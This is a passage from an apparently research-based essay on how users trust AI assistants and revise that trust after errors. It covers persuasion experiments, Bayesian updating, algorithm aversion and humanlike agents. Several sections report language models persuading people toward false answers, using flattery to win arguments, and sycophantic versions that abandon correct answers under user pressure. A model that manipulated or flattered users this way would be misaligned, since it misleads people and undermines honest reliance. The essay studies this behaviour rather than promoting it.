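In Experiment 1, where students got feedback, the always-right model persuaded students who disagreed with it 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. The half-right model's rate fell from 77% to 54%. In Experiment 2, without feedback, the rates did not change systematically in any group. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained.

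Experiment 4 tested whether a good record makes people rely on the model more. GPT-5 won 83% of its first disagreements with people and 90% of its last ones after a perfect record, but the increase wasn't significant. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison was unfair, because 80% of the first arguments were for true answers, compared with about half of the last ones. When they used only first conversations in which the model was equally likely to be arguing for a true or a false answer, its success rose from 74% to 90% (p = .041). Another version of the analysis gave a weaker result (p = .098). Reliance clearly started high, but a good record may still have increased it.

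#### What people noticed without feedback

People without feedback weren't completely blind to errors. In the first conversation of Experiment 2, before the model had any record, students who disagreed with it adopted its answer 88% of the time when it was right and 54% when it was wrong. At the end, they rated how often it had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Always right | Half right | Never right |
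| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With feedback (Experiment 1) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Without feedback (Experiment 2) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Without feedback, students sensed that something was off but couldn't tell a model that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong. On the last question, 89% still followed the always-wrong model, so their suspicion had no visible effect there. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. If so, people may reject a wrong answer without counting it against the assistant.

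The experiments also made errors unusually hard to notice. The first four conversations covered two questions that the student had confidently got right and two that they had confidently got wrong. The always-wrong model disagreed with the two right answers and agreed with the two wrong ones, while the always-right model did the reverse. Both models therefore agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so students could tell which model was right only from the arguments.

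In these experiments, 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong. Outside the laboratory, people are probably right about most things they feel sure of, so a bad assistant would contradict those beliefs more often and be easier to spot.

Across the four experiments, people who were 50% sure of their answer adopted a language model's true answers only about 1 percentage point more often than its false ones. For people who were 90% sure, the gap was about 17 points. This is a problem for everyday use because people often turn to an assistant when they don't know the answer. Self-rated expertise in the subject did not protect people against bad arguments, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade in Experiments 1 to 3.

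### Human advisers and flattery

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the researchers didn't say which. Over all five conversations, people's final answers matched GPT-5's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including questions on which they had agreed from the start. On the last question, people's final answers matched GPT-5's 90% of the time when it had a perfect record and 55% of the time when it had been right on only half the earlier questions. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which was not a significant difference.

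This doesn't show that people trust machines more than a doctor or a knowledgeable colleague, because the human advisers were ordinary participants. The researchers told them which answer to defend, and about half the time it contradicted the answer they had given themselves. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Bad reasons like this may have made their correct answers less convincing.

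Jones and colleagues also classified the tactics used in 3,563 conversations from all four experiments. When a language model flattered a person in its first message, its odds of winning them over were about 2.5 times higher, after the researchers adjusted for how the person had opened the conversation. For a model that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time, that would mean a success rate of about 79%.

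Flattery might make people less inclined to look for mistakes. But nobody assigned flattery at random, so the models may have flattered people who already seemed receptive. Flattery also can't be essential to persuasion, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive while flattering people in only 8% of its conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

The researchers didn't pay participants for correct answers in any of the experiments, and people with something to lose might have argued back more. An assistant that makes an honest mistake might also defend it less forcefully than these models did, or drop it as soon as the user objects.

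### When feedback comes in everyday use

Outside an experiment, users don't see the correct answer after every conversation. Jones and colleagues list kinds of advice for which feedback comes late, is hard to interpret or never comes. The table also includes some cases where feedback comes quickly.

| Feedback | Examples | What the user learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within minutes | Code that crashes, a link that leads nowhere, a menu option that doesn't exist | That this answer was wrong |
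| Months or years later | Financial, dietary and career advice | The outcome, perhaps after forgetting what the assistant said |
| Mixed with other causes | Job applications, business decisions | The outcome, but not whether the assistant was to blame |
| Never | Disputed questions of history or politics, how to handle a quarrel | Nothing beyond their own judgement |

Users miss some errors even when they get quick feedback. They can tell that code is wrong when it crashes, but code that runs may still add up numbers it should have averaged, as in one of the film charts. Kim Kardashian got clearer feedback than most users do when she failed her law tests, but people fail law tests for many reasons besides an assistant's wrong answers.

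Cheng and colleagues found people asking personal questions more often, such as whether to quit a job or leave a partner. These questions belong in the lower half of the table. Someone who leaves a partner on an assistant's advice never finds out how staying would have gone. If such questions make up a growing share of use, people will have fewer chances to learn how reliable their assistant is, even if they pay close attention.

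One person's work can fall into several of these rows. The translator who uses an assistant for first drafts can spot a clumsy German sentence as she reads and look up a European regulation in a few minutes. If she let it translate a contract, she might learn of a wrong clause only in a dispute years later, when she may be using a different assistant.

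## How far do users lower their trust after an error they notice?

Suppose the translator looks up a European regulation that her assistant cited and finds that it doesn't exist. How much less she should trust the next citation depends on what she already knew about the assistant. One false citation should lower her trust a good deal if she has used the assistant for only a week, but hardly at all if she has checked hundreds of its citations and found nearly all of them correct.

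A user whose trust barely changes after an error may be biased or may just be well informed. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, helps distinguish the two. It applies only to her belief about how often the assistant is right, not to whether the assistant seems well-intentioned or how much she stands to lose.

### How far trust should fall

Statisticians often describe a belief about a success rate with a Beta distribution, whose two numbers work like counts of right and wrong answers. A user whose belief is Beta(8,2) expects the assistant to be right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. She updates it by adding one to the first number for each new right answer and one to the second for each new wrong answer.

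Suppose a user estimates that an assistant is right 80% of the time, with her belief represented by Beta(8,2). She then checks ten more answers and finds five right and five wrong. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should fall to 65%, the mean of Beta(13,7). If she lowers it only half as far, to 72.5%, she is doing what psychologists call conservative updating.

Another user also expects 80%, but her belief, Beta(80,20), is based on far more experience. The same ten answers should change it to Beta(85,25), with a mean of about 77%.

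| Starting belief | Mean | After one error | After five right and five wrong | Moving half as far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(8,2) | 80% | 72.7% | 65% | 72.5% |
| Beta(80,20) | 80% | 79.2% | 77.3% | 78.6% |

We can't judge a fall in trust without knowing how firmly the person held the belief beforehand. If the first user's trust falls to 72.5% and the second's to 77.3%, only the first is biased, even though the second looks more stubborn.

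Under Bayes' rule, an error also changes a user's belief more than a success does if the user expects success. One right answer raises the first user's belief by 1.8 points, while one wrong answer lowers it by 7.3. A user who complains that a single mistake cancelled out four good answers may be updating correctly.

In a study by Jones and colleagues, students saw a model give four wrong answers in a row, and 61% still adopted its answer on the fifth question. We can't conclude from this that they updated too little, because nobody measured their beliefs before the errors. Under the benchmark, a student who began at Beta(8,2), with a mean of 80%, should still have given the model a 57% chance of being right (8/14), so following it on a question they felt unsure about would have been sensible. A student who began at Beta(4,1), which has the same mean, should have fallen to 44% (4/9) and picked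 the other answer.

### Moving about half as far

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured beliefs beforehand. They gave 240 American adults ten questions in each of three tasks, for 7,200 trials in all. A simulated assistant was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel-planning questions and 90% of the questions about pictures. On each trial, people either answered the question themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the correct answer and said how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

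To find out how firmly people held their beliefs, the researchers asked two hypothetical questions before each task: what would you think of the AI's accuracy if its next answer were right, and what if it were wrong? Someone at Beta(8,2) should say about 82% and 73%, and someone at Beta(80,20) about 80% and 79%. If *n* is the sum of the two Beta numbers, the gap between the answers should be 1/(*n* + 1), so a gap of 9 points implies an *n* of about 10. After the *t*th answer in a task, Bayes' rule then prescribes a change of

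(outcome − previous Bayesian mean) / (*n* + *t*),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

People adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as this formula prescribes. At that rate, a person at Beta(8,2) would lower their estimate by about 4 percentage points after one error instead of 7. The figure was between 0.47 and 0.49 when the researchers used looser rules about which answers to include.

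However, the main analysis pools right and wrong answers. People's beliefs may have moved half as far after both, or they may have reacted fully to errors and hardly at all to successes, or the reverse. The 0.52 therefore shows that beliefs were slow to change overall, but it is weaker evidence of how people reacted to errors.

The benchmark also depends on people's guesses about how they would react. Many gave unusable guesses, for example that a right answer would lower their opinion of the AI, and the strictest analysis kept only 3,430 belief changes. If people exaggerate how much one answer would sway them, they will look conservative afterwards even if they update correctly. Random noise in their guesses would also tend to lower the figure. "Half" is therefore a rough estimate, though conservatism is still the most likely explanation because psychologists have found it in other tasks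 since the 1960s.

Small changes in belief had small effects on what people did. When people's belief was 10 points higher, their odds of letting the AI answer were 17–20% higher. If the same relationship holds as one person's belief changes over time, a 4-point fall after an error would lower those odds by only 6–7%.

People's stated estimates of an AI's accuracy may also have little to do with how they use its advice. In an experiment for *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI recommended one of two answers, "over 21" or "under 21". Its "under 21" recommendations were right 80% of the time, but people estimated 58%, or 62% if the researchers had given them information about its accuracy. That information also brought their estimate for "over 21" closer to the truth, but it didn't meaningfully change how far the AI's recommendations moved their beliefs.

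### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence that people overreact to errors comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which tested whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used information such as test scores and interview quality to predict how real students had ranked against their classmates. They could then bet on either their own predictions or a statistical model's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

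Before choosing whether to bet on the model, some people saw the results of 15 practice predictions by the model, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though its predictions were better. Across all five studies, people who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, although 610 of those 741 people (82%) had seen it predict better.

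Confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell more for the model than for the human. These are averages for separate groups of people:

| Study | Forecaster | Saw no results | Saw this forecaster's results | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, business students | Model | 3.04 | 2.49 | −0.55 |
| 1 | Oneself | 2.70 | 2.47 | −0.23 |
| 3b, airline passengers | Model | 3.75 | 3.34 | −0.41 |
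| 3b | Oneself | 2.92 | 2.78 | −0.14 |
| 4, business students | Model | 3.30 | 2.86 | −0.44 |
| 4 | Another participant | 3.11 | 2.79 | −0.32 |

Biswas and colleagues describe algorithm aversion as a greater loss of trust than Bayes' rule would suggest. That may be true, but Dietvorst and colleagues can't show it, because they asked about confidence only after people had placed their bets. In their first study, the model's predictions were off by an average of 23 percentiles, so anyone who had expected smaller errors was right to lose confidence in it.

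People also have a lifetime of evidence about their own judgement and almost none about an unfamiliar model. Their belief about themselves may be closer to Beta(80,20) and about the model closer to Beta(8,2), in which case the model's errors should change their belief more. The fourth study gives this explanation some support. When the human forecaster was a stranger, seeing the results lowered confidence in that person nearly as much as it lowered confidence in the model. But the strangers made larger errors than the model, so confidence in them should arguably have fallen further.

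People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in it and in the human, yet most bet on the human. That choice is harder to defend than the loss of confidence, because anyone who had seen the model outperform the human and wanted the money should have bet on the model.

The effect appeared again in a direct replication with 1,036 people, which the researchers ran because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), by the same group, also describes aversion as strongest after people see an algorithm err. In the first study, though, people had to accept all ten of the model's predictions or none. People using an assistant can accept one answer and reject the next, so they can lose confidence in it without giving it up.

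Aversion doesn't seem to be a general dislike of machines. In the 2015 studies, people who had seen no results were more confident in the model than in the human. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people evaluate answers to economic questions and varied the information they got about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. The study found no systematic preference for the human answers. It tested reactions to the source of an answer rather than to errors, so it limits the earlier finding without contradicting it.

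### When an error affects trust in other tasks

After an error, users may lower their trust too little on the task where it happened and too much on other tasks. Biswas and colleagues found that people who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Suppose one person finishes the grammar task believing the AI is right 35% of the time and another believing 75%. The first would rate the AI about 12 to 17 points lower at the start of the picture questions, even though it is equally accurate on them for both people.

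The researchers treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. The same assistant answered in all three tasks, and a system that makes elementary grammar mistakes may well be poor at other things. A user who doesn't know how well the assistant does the next task has some reason to carry over part of what she learned in the last one, though it would be a mistake to keep doing so once she had evidence from the new task.

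Some of the carry-over may also come from differences between people. A person who generally trusts automation would tend to give high ratings at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if neither rating affected the other. In this study, each additional point of general trust on a five-point scale predicted starting beliefs about 8 points higher. The researchers checked that AI literacy and enjoyment of effortful thinking did not explain the carry-over, but they don't report the same check for general trust.

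Distrust can spread to other systems. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, *One Bad Apple* (2024), in which people who had used a poorly performing algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones. In *The AI Double Standard* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis found that people who saw one AI behave harmfully thought worse of AI systems in general. People generalised less from a human's harmful behaviour.

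The milk plant operators did not extend their distrust to independent components, but with software it is harder to tell which systems are independent. Two apps with different names may run on the same underlying model, in which case an error in one is evidence about the other. If they run on different models, a user who extends distrust from one to the other may give up a good assistant because of a bad one.

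### Early and late errors

If an assistant's accuracy never changes, Bayes' rule gives the same final belief whatever order the answers come in. A user who starts at Beta(8,2), which has a mean of 80%, and sees 13 right answers and 1 wrong answer should finish at 87.5%, whether the error came first or last. The immediate drop depends on when the error comes. An error on the first answer should lower her belief by 7 points, while an error after 12 right answers should lower it by only 4, because by then she has more evidence.

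In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving an AI's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly, but reliance fell significantly only after early errors. The researchers suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well and then tolerate an occasional mistake, which would be consistent with Bayes' rule.

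*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) seems to have found that a late error lowers trust more than an early one. The 364 participants watched an AI classify 14 images, and most saw it make a single error. Trust was 3.01 out of 5 when the error came on the last image, compared with 3.11 when it came on the first. It was lowest when the error on the last image was also serious.

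But Freel and colleagues asked about trust only once, at the end. By then, people who saw an early error had watched 13 correct classifications since the mistake, while those who saw a late error had only just seen it. The study therefore compared trust after a recovery with trust before one. Kahr and colleagues measured trust throughout the sequence, so the two results are compatible. A student project described in a 2025 conference abstract from the Berlin University Alliance also found higher trust after an early error than a late one, but no difference in how far people followed the advice.

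Giving extra weight to a late error can be reasonable if the system might be getting worse. Freel and colleagues attribute this extra weight to recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever happened last. That would be a mistake with a classifier that never changes, but if an assistant's maker updates it without notice, its latest answers are better evidence of how it performs now than its old ones.

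Trust tends to fall at once after an error and return slowly. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people saw a language model answer 20 trivia questions and get the third one wrong. Their trust dropped immediately, then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. This pattern alone doesn't show that they overreacted, because a user who updates by Bayes' rule can show it too. If she starts at Beta(8,2) and sees two right answers, she expects the assistant to be right 83% of the time. One error lowers that to 77%, and she needs five more right answers to get back to 83%, each raising her estimate by less than the one before.

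Recovery isn't certain either. Among the seven people in Rejc's juice-machine study who avoided all the assistant's errors, trust fell sharply in the first task and stayed low through two tasks without errors.

### Serious errors and irritating ones

Users have good reason to treat a wrong drug dose as more serious than a misspelt street name, but a tally of right and wrong answers counts them equally. The expected harm from relying on an assistant is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause, so one serious error can justify more caution even if the assistant is no less accurate than before. The Beta benchmark doesn't measure how much more caution is justified.

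Freel and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were either screening images for military threats or protecting children on social media. All the errors were false alarms: the AI flagged something harmless. Trust averaged 3.03 after serious errors and 3.27 after minor ones, and the gap was wider when the error came last (2.72 compared with 3.35). One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

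The researchers conclude that late, serious errors damage trust mainly when the stakes are high, because the differences were significant only in the military setting. The evidence for this is weak. Trust after a late, serious error was 0.85 points lower than after no error in the military setting, and 0.55 points lower on social media. The social media drop is also sizeable, but it was not significant with about 23 people in each group and a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The overall analysis found no significant effect of the setting, alone or in combination with severity and timing. The study shows that severity affects trust, but it remains unclear whether the setting does.

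The cause of a failure matters as well as its consequences. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, collected 199 real failures of assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They asked 268 people to imagine some of these failures happening to them, then to rate their confidence in the assistant from 0 to 100%. The questions covered ability, benevolence and integrity, the three beliefs on which Mayer and colleagues base trust. These are some of the results for the first two:

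| Failure | Ability | Benevolence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misreads an ambiguous request | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| Switches on when nobody called it | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Gives false information | 44.0 | 54.3 |
| Doesn't respond when called | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Keeps listening after the request ends | 38.5 | 47.0 |

Users were most forgiving when their request was ambiguous. For example, someone asked the age of Johnny Walker, a fighter, and was told when the whisky company was founded. Users tended to blame themselves for such failures. They rated an assistant's ability lower when it kept listening and wasted their time than when it gave them false information. False information most reduced ratings of its integrity, which the survey measured by asking whether the assistant would avoid harming its users.

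This complicates calibration, because an annoying failure isn't always dangerous. A user who loses more trust over a delay than over a false answer may come to prefer an assistant that is quick but wrong. However, participants didn't rate their trust before imagining the failures, so the figures show which failures left trust lower, but not how far it fell. People may also react differently when a false answer has real consequences for them.

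In interviews, Baughan and colleagues found that people often stopped using the assistant for the task that had failed, kept using it for simple things such as playing music, and later tried the failed task again. After the assistant misheard a name, one of the twelve interviewees placed the next few calls by hand before trying it again. This suggests that some users' distrust stays mostly limited to the task that failed, which fits the finding that only 30 to 40% of a change in trust carries over between tasks.

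### When users think they could do better alone

A user can lose some trust in an assistant and still rely on it if she has no better option. Her confidence in her own judgment can change that decision, as the second study by Dietvorst and colleagues shows. Everyone saw both their own results and the model's, but some people earned money for predictions within 20 percentiles, an easier target than the usual five. They were more confident in their own predictions than people with harder payment rules (3.20 compared with 2.67 out of 5) and less likely to bet on the model's. The two groups were equally confident in the model, and the difference in self-confidence accounted for the difference in betting.

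Biswas and colleagues found the same trade-off with their simulated assistant. Among people with equal belief in the AI, those 10 points more confident in themselves had about 14% lower odds of letting it answer. Algorithm aversion may therefore be strongest among people who believe they have a good alternative, whether or not they do. The translator would probably stop using the assistant for German after a few bad sentences, because she can write German herself, but she might tolerate worse errors in its tax advice.

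Expertise protects people against bad advice, but experts may also reject good advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), people without expertise judged art and professionals judged skin conditions, and both groups received misleading AI advice. Accuracy fell from 51% to 34% in the art task and from 51% to 44% in dermatology. The professionals resisted wrong advice 85% of the time when their initial answer was right, compared with 67% for the non-experts. But when their initial answer was wrong, they switched to correct advice only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. The tasks also differed, so expertise may not explain the whole gap.

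### Do any of these experiments reach late-stage trust?

None of the experiments on errors described so far lasted long enough to test trust over a long relationship. Dietvorst and colleagues' laboratory studies took about 20 minutes, Freel and colleagues' took about 14, and participants in the Biswas experiment answered 30 questions. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions uses single sessions, which can't show whether effects persist.

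*The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people made decisions about corporate credit ratings over three sessions. With experience, their first estimates came to resemble the AI's suggestions and their accuracy improved, but they rarely stopped anchoring on those first estimates. They were learning from the AI while still hesitating to follow its advice on each case, which looks more like cautious updating than growing deference.

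The two-week delivery-planning experiment in *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* gave people time to learn how an AI tended to behave, but was probably too short for many of them to start identifying with a planning tool. The logistics experts interviewed for *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* had used their tool for several years and came to trust it while recognising its imperfections. But nobody had measured their beliefs before and after particular errors, so the interviews can't show how much those errors changed their beliefs.

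Running the same experiments for longer would not solve the problem, because the simple benchmark works badly when someone has used an assistant for a long time. If the translator starts at Beta(8,2) and then checks 300 answers, of which 270 are right, she will put the assistant's accuracy at about 90%. If the next ten answers are all wrong, the formula lowers her estimate only to 87%. Yet if errors are independent, an assistant that is right 90% of the time has a one in ten billion chance of getting all ten wrong, so she should conclude that something has changed, perhaps through an update. If she had counted only the last 50 answers before the errors, 45 of them right, the same ten errors would have lowered her estimate to 75%.

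Bias is also harder to detect in experienced users. A user at Beta(80,20) trusts the assistant to be right 80% of the time. After seeing five right and five wrong answers, she should lower that to 77.3%. If she lowers it by only half as much, she ends at 78.6%, and a survey would struggle to detect the 1.4-point difference. For a user at Beta(8,2), the same ten answers produce a difference of 7.5 points. To produce that difference in the experienced user, researchers would have to show her a hundred answers, half of them wrong.

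## Does identifying with an assistant make users discount its errors?

Suppose two translators, Ines and Ruth, use the same assistant for the same kind of work. Both expect it to be right 80% of the time, and they are equally sure of that. Ines thinks of it as a good tool. Ruth's trust is identification-based, meaning she believes that it cares about accuracy as she does and wants the same things for her clients. Then both look up a European regulation that the assistant cited and find that it invented it.

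The hypothesis is that Ruth will lower her trust less than Ines will.

The test of whether users discount errors is how far their trust falls, not where it ends up. Suppose Ruth had started at 90%, with a belief of Beta(9,1). After one error, Bayes' rule would take her to 82%, while Ines, at Beta(8,2), would go from 80% to 73%. Ruth would still trust the assistant more than Ines does, without having discounted the error. A study that measures trust only once, after the errors, can't distinguish higher initial trust from resistance to evidence.

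Experience has to be equal too. People who identify with an assistant have often used it for longer, and one error should lower a long-standing user's trust much less, whatever she feels about the assistant. Researchers could allow for this by comparing each user's fall in trust with the fall that Bayes' rule prescribes for her:

actual fall = *a* + *b* × prescribed fall + *c* × identification.

The hypothesis predicts that *c* is negative. If *c* is positive, identification makes errors do more damage.

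### Identification and what researchers measure instead

Hardly anyone has measured identification with an assistant. Most studies measure or manipulate something close to it:

| | What it means | What Ruth might say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | Taking the assistant's aims and values to be one's own | "It wants the text to be right, just as I do" |
| Attachment | Wanting to keep it, and missing it when it has gone | "I'd be upset if they switched it off" |
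| Liking | Finding it pleasant to deal with | "It's good company" |
| Perceived humanness | Seeing human traits in it | "I forget it's a machine" |
| Perceived warmth | Seeing it as friendly and well-meaning | "It's always kind to me" |

A user can have any one of these without the others. Ruth, for example, could think her assistant shares her standards and still find its manner irritating.

A Japanese survey suggests that people can feel an AI thinks as they do without seeing it as human. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Shibuya (2026) analysed answers from 2,400 adults, 323 of whom said that the AI's reasoning resembled their own. Some respondents had consulted AI about something they couldn't tell others. This was true of 8.9% of people who felt neither similarity nor relief at talking to a non-human, 16.8% of those who felt only the similarity, 40.7% of those who felt only the relief, and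 52.5% of the 61 who felt both.

The people who confided in the AI most often saw it as similar to themselves and were glad that it wasn't a person. However, people can think alike without sharing values, and the survey didn't ask about errors. People may also have started to see the similarity only after confiding in the AI.

### How could identification protect trust?

Ruth might blame herself for the false citation, perhaps because she asked in a hurry or forgot to say which country's law she needed. Baughan and colleagues found that users of voice assistants tend to blame themselves when their request was ambiguous. Users who identify with an assistant might also blame themselves for failures that had nothing to do with their request. If so, Ruth's confidence in her prompting should fall while her trust in the assistant holds. The effect should be weaker for errors that no wording could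 have prevented.

She might also treat one invented regulation as untypical if she believes she knows what the assistant is really like. That is hard to keep up through ten of them, so any discounting should fade as the errors repeat. A user with long experience of the assistant would also treat a single error as an exception, but would have good reason to.

Or the user might forgive the assistant because it seems to mean well. An error would then lower her rating of its ability as much as usual, but not her belief in its benevolence. This is partly reasonable, because good intentions are a reason not to expect deceit, but they don't make the next citation more accurate. This kind of forgiveness should disappear if the error benefited the company behind the assistant, for example if the assistant recommended a partner's bad product.

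Finally, Ruth may be defending a choice that has become part of how she sees herself. If she has built her business around the assistant and recommended it to colleagues, admitting it is unreliable means admitting she misjudged it. This explanation doesn't require her to think the assistant has values. It predicts more discounting among people who chose an assistant and praised it publicly than among people whose employer imposed it, even if both groups identify with it equally.

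### Humanlike agents

The best-known evidence that some kind of bond slows the loss of trust comes from research on perceived humanness. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. People lost trust in the more humanlike agents more slowly, especially under uncertainty. Most of the difference between the agents disappeared when they responded to their failures in a humanlike way, such as by apologising.

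This design measures trust as the errors accumulate, as a test of the hypothesis should. But people may have expected the computer to be nearly perfect, as users of automation often do. If so, a steeper fall in trust would only reflect a higher starting point.

In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) tried to replicate this result and found little support for it. They had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. On each trial, participants guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. The agents were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, then to 50% and finally to zero. Trust fell in somewhat different ways for the four agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Every participant saw all four agents, so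 differences between people are unlikely to have hidden a strong effect.

Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, report that simple humanlike cues neither made an automated agent seem human nor improved trust in it. Law, Følstad and van As (2022), in *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots*, studied customer-service chatbots that broke down mid-conversation, and their results also cast doubt on the effect of humanlikeness. People who lost trust during a breakdown did not carry their distrust into the next task, but humanlikeness doesn't seem to be the reason.

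The effect may also depend on where people live. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) found that humanlike design made people see more human traits in an AI, but its effects on trust and engagement differed around the world. The 2016 contrast between a plain computer and an avatar is dated, because nearly every assistant now converses fluently.

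### A robot that fails but pays attention

The experiment closest to the hypothesis, reported in *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), had 80 students take turns with a robotic dog to search an outdoor area for ten cubes, five of which carried symbols needed to decipher a two-word code. For half the students the dog reliably found useful cubes, and for the other half it found only one. Within each half, the dog followed some students around, danced when they found a useful cube and hung its head when they didn't. It kept its distance from the others and ignored them.

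The students then solved nine visual puzzles. For each one, the dog indicated an answer by standing next to it, and the dog was wrong on five of the harder puzzles. Nobody told the students which answers were right. Afterwards they rated how much they trusted the dog's abilities.

When the dog had searched well, its attentiveness made little difference. When it had searched badly, students who had worked with the attentive dog gave it much higher trust ratings (p < .001) and followed more of its wrong answers (p = .05) than students whose dog had ignored them. They trusted it about as much as other students trusted a dog that had searched well.

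We would expect this pattern if attentiveness softened the effect of failure. If attentiveness just made people trust the dog more, it should have raised trust in the competent dog too, unless that trust was already near its maximum. The students also noticed the failures, rating the incompetent dog's competence at 5.5 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.0 for the competent one.

In the interviews, 68% of the students with the attentive but incompetent robot dog described high trust in it, compared with 30% of those whose dog was neither attentive nor competent. One said, "Just like me, it sometimes missed things or made mistakes". The researchers call this identification, and it resembles treating an error as understandable. But feeling that a robot is fallible "like me" involves similarity and sympathy, and the students didn't say that the dog shared their values. The researchers also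 didn't measure identification with a questionnaire.

Another student gave a different reason for trusting the attentive dog: "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is". This student took attentiveness as evidence of ability. Trusting the dog more for that reason isn't obviously a bias, because a robot must perceive a good deal to follow a person and react to what they find. The inference was wrong, since a hidden researcher was controlling the dog, but the student had no way of knowing that.

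The researchers also measured trust only at the end, so the attentive dog may have won more trust in the first minute, before it failed at anything, and then lost just as much trust as the other dog did. Unlike most companies selling an assistant, the researchers told all the students that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes, which gave everyone a reason to excuse its errors.

### Warm and flattering models

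An assistant that agrees with its user seems to share her views, which is closer to identification than a friendly tone or a human face. Many language models agree with users or flatter them when they shouldn't, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. If apparent agreement protects trust, users should be slower to lose trust in sycophantic models.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that either affirmed what they had done or didn't. Those whom the model affirmed became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Across both experiments, people trusted the affirming model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

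In the other experiment, people read disputes in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. A model that told the narrator otherwise arguably gave a bad answer, and people trusted it. But nobody told them the community's verdict, so they had no reason to see the answer as a mistake. The experiment shows how agreement wins trust, but it didn't test what happens when users discover an error.

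A newer experiment suggests that there is a limit to how much agreeing with users can increase their trust. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an ordinary GPT model, given no special instructions, with three versions told to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. They trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one (3.73 compared with 4.26 out of 5), but did not trust either sycophantic version significantly more than the ordinary one.

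In separate tests, a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. The participants never saw these tests. They were discussing matters of opinion, so they could rate an unreliable assistant highly without ignoring any errors.

The two studies' findings are compatible because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with one that pushed back. Naveed and Fain included an ordinary model that already agreed with users' stated views at least 70% of the time on standard tests, and making it agree even more brought no benefit. People seem to rate an assistant lower when it challenges them, rather than higher whenever it agrees more.

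Too much flattery can even reduce trust. In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that agreement raised trust when the model's tone was neutral, because the model seemed authentic. When the model also paid compliments, agreement made it seem less authentic and lowered trust. Someone who suspects that an assistant agrees with everyone has little reason to think it shares her values. The flattering models in the experiments by Jones and colleagues won more arguments, but a model can win an argument without the other person feeling any lasting bond.

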